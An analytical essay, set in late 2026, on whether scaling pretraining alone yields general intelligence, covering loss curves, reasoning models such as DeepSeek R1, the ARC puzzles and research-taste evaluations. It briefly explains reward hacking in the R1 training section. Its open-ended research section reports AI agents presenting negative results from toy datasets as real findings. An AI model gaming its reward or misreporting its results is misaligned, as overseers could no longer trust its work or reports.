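Few defenders of language models as a path to general intelligence committed to scaling alone, the claim that more pretraining of the same kind is enough. But between 2020 and 2023, larger models kept doing things that smaller ones had failed at, and the claim looked much more plausible than it had before GPT-3.

### Marcus's prompts on a newer model

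Marcus's January 2020 essay on GPT-2 listed simple prompts that the model had continued badly. For a prompt in which someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. It also wrote that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus described GPT-2 as a huge experiment in whether a system that starts as a blank slate can learn to understand the world from data, and wrote that the experiment had so far failed.

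In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results on Astral Codex Ten. The model counted three trophies and four cookies, and wrote that the person from Mykonos speaks Greek. GPT-2 had written that anyone who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle will "get sick of it fast", while the newer model wrote that they will probably die. Alexander counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strictly the answers are judged.

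In one of the failures, a prompt about keys left in a pub ended "My keys are now", and the model's completion placed them in a purse. Alexander blamed the wording, since people who say "now" usually mean that something has moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, the model's answer placed them on the table in the bar.

Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed later in 2020, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. It got the half point on a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a smart bathing suit. The model's answer still had him wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander concluded that the failures Marcus pointed out tended to disappear in the next model, within a year or two.

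Alexander's rerun is weaker evidence for scale than it looks, because he retried only the questions the old model had failed and so could find improvements but not new mistakes. Davis and Marcus's own rerun that month also included questions the old model had got right, and the newer version did hardly any better overall.

Alexander called the newer model bigger, but Marcus, in a reply quoted on Astral Codex Ten, called it InstructGPT. That was OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it had post-trained on human examples and ratings, and none of them was larger than the original. The second comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of post-training. The first is better evidence about scaling, because GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, but it mixes the effects of size and post-training.

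### De Freitas and the scaling challenges

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said solving the remaining scaling challenges would deliver AGI.

His list of those challenges included smarter memory, more types of data and greater efficiency as well as bigger models, so he was not predicting that more pretraining on text would be enough. He was saying that the remaining work was engineering and required neither a new theory of intelligence nor Marcus's symbols.

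### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

By late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that computing power was still growing but the supply of data wasn't, because there is only one internet.

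He went further in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", only with much bigger computers. He doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform what models could do.

Sutskever had already said much of this to Patel in 2023, so he had mostly changed his emphasis, though people often present the change as a reversal. He also had a new stake in the question, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less computing power than OpenAI and needed research ideas to matter more than scale.

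OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's, and wrote that everything was a little better, though in ways that were hard to point to. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students, up from 9.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost a fraction as much to run, solved 87.3%. GPT-4.5 was so expensive that OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July 2025.

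Meta had similar trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters that it announced in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had still not released it at the end of the year.

Legal writers soon took up the idea of a wall. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their AI rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, while growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

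In November 2024 Marcus claimed vindication, writing that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, as he had warned in his 2022 essay. The essay had raised the possibility that scaling would run out, at a time when few people in the industry wanted to hear it. But it did not say when this would happen, so a slowdown at any later date could be counted as confirmation. It also suggested that returns might already be diminishing in March 2022, before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which was a large improvement on anything then available.

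It is also unclear whether the slowdown happened because pretraining had stopped working. If a company can gain more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining for the same money, it will put off its next big pretraining run even if that run would have worked. An outsider looking only at released models couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Much better evidence appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the third model about 47%.

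*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on that model.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little in loss. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. So from 2023 to late 2025, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

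OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Private code is much less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data, and the measurement excludes anything a model learned after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI's.

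A sample of code can't show how well a model predicts novels or medical notes. Toby Ord objected that recent models have had more code in their training, so they might have improved on code in particular. He also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

Another concern, mentioned in Don't Worry About the Vase, is that the figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, which would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were. This would explain part of the apparent slowdown, but not the 2026 acceleration, which came long after the change.

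In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the objection about code on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. For each, he measured the underlying pretrained model's loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and his results barely changed with which one he used. This makes Ord's first objection less worrying, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's models behave the same way.

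The losses of different companies' models can't be compared directly. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company uses its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, and a developer can also shift its figures by changing the training mixture or the test format.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats OpenAI's record as confirmation that pretraining never hit a plateau and was merely "boring" while attention went to reinforcement learning. This is right about 2026 but too favorable to pretraining in the three years before. Raschka also wishes OpenAI had plotted loss against computation instead of dates. Without such a plot, nobody outside the company can tell whether the loss fell because OpenAI scaled up the same methods or because it changed them.

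### Why the loss fell faster

Under the 2020 scaling law, the loss falls a little more slowly each year if computation grows steadily. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires either a sudden jump in computation or an improvement in something else, for which there are at least four candidates.

More computation is the only one of the four that would directly support scaling alone. OpenAI hasn't said how much it used, but Anthropic has given some indication for its own models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. He included models that had advanced the frontier. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training four years earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Most of these Claude models therefore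 used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, so the increase in computation explains rather little of the progress at Anthropic.

The second and third candidates are better data and better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses because the training data differed, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much computation, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much.

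Those models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's upper limit. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since bigger networks are prone to break down during training.

If a new design helps more at larger scale, and a company adopts it while also building a larger model, there is no single answer to how much of the gain came from size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves only 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but is worth four times as much computation at 10²⁵.

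The fourth candidate is AI that helps with the research. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's statement that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably mainly because of AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that the speed-up could be anywhere from 30% to a tripling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

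*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's jump. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of saved-up research, and the additional computation it had acquired, all at once. The timing fits, since the bend in METR's graph is in February and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the slope since then reflects a one-time catch-up and should flatten.

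Catching up on a backlog can't be the full explanation if other companies had a similar jump without a similar backlog. 机器之心 reports that the loss of an unreleased Anthropic model also dropped sharply in November, but one model is weak evidence. The next year of figures should help show whether AI-assisted research contributed, because a speed-up from that research should last, while the effect of catching up will fade.

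Most of these explanations involve new ingredients. A falling loss therefore shows that pretraining still works, but not that a larger version of 2020's pretraining would have achieved the same results.

### Models without reasoning training

A fair test of scaling alone would compare models that differ in pretraining but have no reasoning training. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to one. Anthropic's reply to OpenAI sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside a capability index that combines many tests, and oaoage lists the figures:

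| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained ten points over GPT-4o with a 3% fall in loss, so better pretraining made a more capable model. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, reports that the GPT-4.5 team considered loss a better guide than benchmarks because a small improvement in loss can bring a large change in behavior. GPT-4.5's gain supports that view. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

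Ivanov found that open models' scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. This suggests that roughly half of the recent progress in those models came from something other than better text prediction. Better prediction still contributed substantially, which is one reason to doubt that pretraining stopped mattering once reasoning models arrived.

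According to a table by Epoch AI, every model that set a record on its capability index between March 2025 and March 2026 was a reasoning model. The planning experiments also suggest that models without reasoning training lag behind, since GPT-4.1, one such model, solved none of the disguised tasks.

All of these models without reasoning training predate the 2026 improvement in pretraining, and companies don't seem to have published results for newer models with pretraining alone. OpenAI could run an informative test fairly cheaply by giving the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra just enough post-training to follow instructions, then testing it on the 2025 benchmarks. This wouldn't entirely isolate the effect of pretraining, because recent training data contain a lot of text written by reasoning models, and a new model can learn their habits by predicting it.

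### Loss, known errors, the wall and scaling alone

The prediction that loss would keep falling has held so far. It is open-ended, so no result can permanently confirm it, and OpenAI's models changed little for almost three years. Kaplan and colleagues also predicted in 2020 that the scaling laws they had measured would break down at or before roughly a trillion parameters. That prediction cannot be checked because leading companies no longer publish their models' sizes together with their loss.

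Larger models were expected to fix known errors, and GPT-4 made none of the errors Alexander had retested, though its size is probably only part of the reason. Branwen's forecast about benchmarks like WinoGrande was also largely accurate. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, against about 94% for people, and most estimates put its size far below his limit of 10 trillion parameters. Larger models can still make new errors, as the question about the car wash shows.

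The claim that pretraining had hit a wall has failed, if a wall means a limit that more work can't get past. But it fairly described what OpenAI's customers could see in 2025, and people who said only that pretraining had slowed down were right. Marcus's original claim, that the returns might already be diminishing, can't be judged right or wrong, because "might" rules out very little and the scaling laws had implied diminishing returns from the beginning. The other half of his claim, that larger models predict words better without genuine comprehension, can't be judged either, because the two sides have no agreed test for comprehension. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning has the same problem.

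The prediction that scaling pretraining alone would lead to general intelligence cannot be scored either, because it has no date and the companies that could have tested it changed course after GPT-4.5. The evidence does make it look unlikely that general intelligence will arrive this way. Developers got more from adding reinforcement learning than from another tenfold increase in pretraining, and the later gains in pretraining seem to owe a lot to better data and methods. A large enough GPT-3 might still have succeeded, but at enormous expense.

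Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would need only minor additions and no further paradigm shift. People could still disagree about whether he was right after AGI arrives. If the first AGI is a reasoning model, judging the forecast will require deciding whether training a language model by reinforcement learning to work through problems is a new paradigm or another addition. His list of permitted additions doesn't mention this kind of training.

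## How reasoning models changed the picture

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Over the next two years, results from such models refuted several of the critics' claims about planning and mathematics, and both sides said this confirmed their views. Defenders argued that a reasoning model is a language model with more training, while critics replied that developers had finally added something that text prediction lacked. OpenAI kept o1's training secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained a similar model.

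### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on example answers. It went straight to reinforcement learning, which repeated these steps:

1. Take a question that a program can mark, such as a math problem with a known answer or a programming problem with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 answers, each with its reasoning first.
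3. Have a program score each answer for being correct and for keeping to the required format.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment for each answer depends on how its score compares with the other 15:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

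DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these training steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million in total. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school competition with short numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human participants. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had graded its reasoning or shown it how to do this. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

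Once a model has learned to reason at length, developers can let it work longer on each question. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its model's answers late in training, both their accuracy and their length jumped. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the model's AIME score further, to 86.7%.

This first model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then rewarded it for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered its performance. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the next stage used about 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general questions as well.

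No program can mark an answer to a general question, so DeepSeek trained a second network to predict which answers its older model, DeepSeek-V3, would rate higher. It used these predictions as rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. With more steps, the model being trained might learn to exploit flaws in the second network instead of writing better answers. This is called reward hacking, and it is much harder when the reward comes from a program that compares a number with the right answer.

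### ARC before reasoning models

Chollet's ARC puzzles test the ability to infer an unfamiliar rule from about three examples. For years they were among the critics' best evidence. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a hand-written program that searched through combinations of grid operations. GPT-3 solved none when researchers simply gave it the puzzles. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5%, although by then language models could pass many professional exams.

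In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for progress on the puzzles. Chollet argued that a language model stores a huge number of small procedures from its training data and retrieves whichever one fits. He expected a bigger model to store more but still be unable to work out a new one. He still recommended program synthesis, now combined with neural networks.

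Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that gave the right output on the puzzle's examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. Chollet saw this as a case of the approach he had recommended, while a defender of language models could point out that an ordinary language model wrote all the programs. By the end of the year, the best competition entry reached 55.5%. Several leading teams trained their networks a little further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

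### The o3 result

In December 2024 OpenAI and the ARC Prize announced that o3, a new reasoning model, had solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles, about as many as a typical person recruited online. It made six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%.

The organizers first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to about $200 after OpenAI published prices for a comparable model. By those estimates, the expensive setting cost between $3,400 and $34,000 per puzzle. A person would solve one for about $5. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, so he considered the cost part of the result.

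He nevertheless called o3 a genuine breakthrough, because no amount of extra computation would have let GPT-4 do this. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on about 300 of the public ARC puzzles. The rules allowed this, but the people who scored as well had no such practice. The version OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored 53% at a medium setting. OpenAI said this version had not trained on ARC puzzles and used less computation, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lack of practice.

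### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize had already released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average participant solved about 60%. The leading models scored in single digits, and the publicly released o3 solved less than 3%.

These scores rose quickly too. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. There was some evidence of contamination. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and the organizers noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the right color for each digit, although nobody had given it that mapping. The model had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. That wouldn't give it the answers to private puzzles, but it would make them more familiar than Chollet intended.

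ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People could complete all of the games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because a model that needs ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets only 1% of the credit. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the launch scores are a poor guide to what models could do by December.

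Chollet predicted in 2019 that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. On the most natural reading, this prediction has failed. The version of o3 that matched people on the original puzzles could not learn to solve slightly harder puzzles of the same kind, let alone a wide range of other tasks. ARC turned out to be easier to solve without general intelligence than he had hoped.

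His claim that larger models of the old kind would not solve the puzzles has proved much more accurate. Despite its extra pretraining, GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the original set.

### Who predicted reasoning models

R1 is a language model in the usual sense. It produces one token at a time, and when someone uses it, it runs without a separate search program, checker or hand-written rules. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to predict the text of R1's answers, which made them much better at reasoning than the ordinary versions of the same models.

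However, R1's training included feedback from an outside program on whether answers were right, which predicting text can't provide. Critics can reasonably call that a new ingredient, though whether they had asked for it beforehand is a separate question.

Among the critics, Kambhampati has the best claim to having anticipated reasoning models. Seven months before o1 came out, his group proposed pairing language models with checkers and said the models could also be trained on the plans the checkers approved. He later described reinforcement learning as gradually compiling the checker's verdicts into the model, which is a fair description of what DeepSeek did. But his group also said in the original paper that language models could not plan by themselves, and models trained this way now can.

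Chollet's claim is weaker. He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning and used a second network to evaluate them, which would make it a form of the program search he had long recommended. OpenAI employees replied that o3 was just a language model trained with more reinforcement learning. R1 shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need a separate search procedure, although o3's 1,024 attempts at a puzzle were a crude kind of search. Chollet was right if any written chain of reasoning counts as a program, but by that standard so was anyone who expected models to work step by step.

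R1 has no separate symbolic parts of the kind Marcus wanted to add in 2020. In July 2025 he argued that reasoning models had vindicated him because many of them write and run Python code, and a Python interpreter manipulates symbols by explicit rules. That is a good point about systems with tools, but it doesn't explain the models that matched classical planners or won olympiad gold medals without tools.

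Some defenders had also expected the change. Branwen and, by his own account, Amodei had expected reinforcement learning to play a role alongside text prediction, and Sutskever had expected models to need dedicated training in reasoning. People who thought scaling alone would be enough did not predict reasoning models and can't count them as a successful prediction.

The method dates from March 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google, who were on neither side of the debate, published STaR as a way to improve language models. In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. R1's training is a larger and more refined version of the same loop, so the defenders have the stronger argument about what kind of system R1 is. The critics were right that larger-scale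 pretraining alone would not have been enough, at least at any size that developers tried.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has, reasoning models' abilities come mostly from pretraining. DeepSeek's formula gives one reason to think reinforcement learning works this way. The model learns from a question only if at least one of its 16 answers is right. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 will include a right answer. Training therefore works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

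In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave pretrained models and their reasoning-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reasoning models did much better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up when given a few hundred and often solved more problems. The extra training had apparently made correct answers more frequent but slightly narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

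More attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But luck can't explain the whole effect, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found that the pretrained models usually had at least one sound solution.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards raised its score on a set of math problems by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had. But random rewards didn't work on other families of models, so results from Qwen alone are a poor basis for general conclusions.

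NVIDIA researchers found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. Before this training, the model failed every attempt at some logic puzzles that it later solved reliably. Longer training can build on itself because it makes very rare answers common, and the model can then reach new answers by starting from them.

The claim that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities also needs a limit on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts even GPT-2 would write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With a limit of a few hundred attempts, the evidence suggests that short training on familiar problems mostly draws out existing abilities and that long training can add new ones. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and leading companies now use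 far more reinforcement learning than any of these experiments did.

The distinction also matters less in practice. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. If training makes it right 80 times in a hundred, that person can do something new with it, wherever the ability came from.

### The claim that success is confined to checkable tasks

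LeCun told Gamble in 2026 that language models work well for coding and math because "mere manipulation of symbols" is "the substrate of reasoning" there. He said they are "just never going to get there" in everyday tasks that take common sense and planning. He considers real reasoning a kind of search, and he described written chains of reasoning as a very inefficient way to approximate it, saying that language models cannot search for an answer.

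The evidence supports his point about inefficiency, since o3 used a lot of compute to solve puzzles made of colored grids. His remark about search is harder to defend, because R1-Zero learned to try an approach, detect a problem and try another.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun had said that language models were incapable of reasoning. He made an exception for mathematics only after they had succeeded at it. By Popper's standard, such a change is acceptable if the revised claim can fail a new test, and this one can. He was less careful in May 2026, when he again made no exception for mathematics and told Axios that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning."

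Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. This distinction differs somewhat from LeCun's. It is easy to check whether a robot has folded a towel, for example, but folding it isn't symbol manipulation. Choosing a research question can happen entirely in words, but it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

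The training method could plausibly produce such a gap. R1-Zero was trained only on checkable tasks and was much weaker at writing and answering general questions, though its lack of training in how to talk to people may also have contributed. DeepSeek's limited use of a second network as a judge shows why developers can't apply the same method to every task.

Tasks also differ in how easily their answers can be checked. An olympiad proof written in ordinary language is right or wrong, but it takes an expert to tell. OpenAI's gold-medal model could write such proofs, so success already extended somewhat beyond tasks that a simple program can mark.

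### Two research questions without a score

Kapoor and Narayanan base their view partly on their own experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two AI papers that their authors had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments, and asked it to write a paper good enough for the same kind of conference. The original authors then graded the results.

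They gave the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the programming without help and had proposed directions similar to those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

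The agents scored 3 out of 4 and 2 out of 4 for originality, higher than for most other qualities. Their main weakness was judging whether a piece of research was good enough and deciding what to do if it wasn't.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The test covered only two papers, and no human team attempted the same questions in six days, though the original authors had taken months. The result still looks solid for these two cases, because Kirgis and colleagues found the same problems when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. But one round of tests can't show that a gap is growing.

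An agent can complete a task even when it is long and messy. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier experiment from the same project, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on the App Store. It needed help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The task was long and practical, but the agent could check whether it had succeeded.

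### Hard-to-score tasks at METR

In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, and were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had already used a set of rated arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026), so repeating that test on later models would be an easy way to see how fast the gap between models and people is closing.

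Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about such tasks. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, scored 60% at its highest effort, while guessing would score 50%. The model was closer to guessing than to the researchers, but because researchers disagree on some pairs, the estimated human score is only 27 points above guessing.

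### TasteVal

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which is meant to measure the part of "research taste" that consists of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A model acting as the researcher describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back. The researcher then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours on one high-end chip or five days have passed.

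The eight tasks included selecting training data for a language model. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best human attempt at each task. If a model needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 40, it is twice as efficient.

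By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. With 24 people and eight tasks, the standard was on average the best of three attempts. That is a respectable comparison, though an easier one than the best of all 24 experts on every task. Each Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled relative to the experts' only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Unlike the strongest human participants, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

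TasteVal measures how well models choose experiments for a given problem, but not how well they choose the problem itself. Its tasks are also deliberately easy to check, with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. It therefore shows that models can exercise good judgment in an area where critics had doubted they could, but it gives little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

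Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI classifier to check whether 540 of the models' submissions contained anything new. It found no components that weren't already in the literature. The human submissions had no new components either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

In a variation on four of the study's tasks, the models could not see their scores and didn't know how the final score would be computed. This is closer to real research, where people usually have to invent their own measure of progress. Efficiency roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The human experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison with them was also unfair to the models.

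The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one when scores were visible and about nine times as efficient when they were hidden. If the gap were growing, the newer model should have improved less with hidden scores. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a growing gap, but they do not suggest one. However, the task was still scored when the scores were hidden, and the models knew this, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

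### What would settle it

On current evidence, models are clearly weaker at open-ended research than at checkable tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the gap is growing, because that requires testing several generations of models on both kinds of task and comparing each generation with people. TasteVal's hidden-score tasks are a good start, but they would be more informative with more tasks and with human experts who also can't see their scores.

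Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with better models. They could make the results harder to dispute by asking some human researchers to answer the same questions in the same six days, and by having reviewers grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. The two sides would also need to agree on a threshold in advance, such as reviewers accepting at least as many papers from agents as from people, over 20 or more questions, by the end of 2028.

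Even a success on that test could have two explanations. Practice on checkable tasks might carry over to open-ended work, or developers might find good ways to reward open-ended work directly. To find out which, a company could take one pretrained model, give it reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, and test it on research questions before and after. Testing LeCun's version of the claim would require a different experiment, in which a robot practices a household chore millions of times and a program marks each attempt. The chore would be checkable but not symbol manipulation, so if the robot still couldn't learn it, that would support LeCun's explanation over Kapoor's.

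## Critics' claims that have largely held up

Five of the critics' complaints about reliability and learning still hold in December 2026, though some of the problems are far smaller than when the critics first raised them. The critics were wrong more often about planning and mathematics.

### Confident falsehoods

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". Marcus repeated the phrase in June 2022 and said it applied to every newer model. Researchers usually call a model's confident falsehoods hallucinations.

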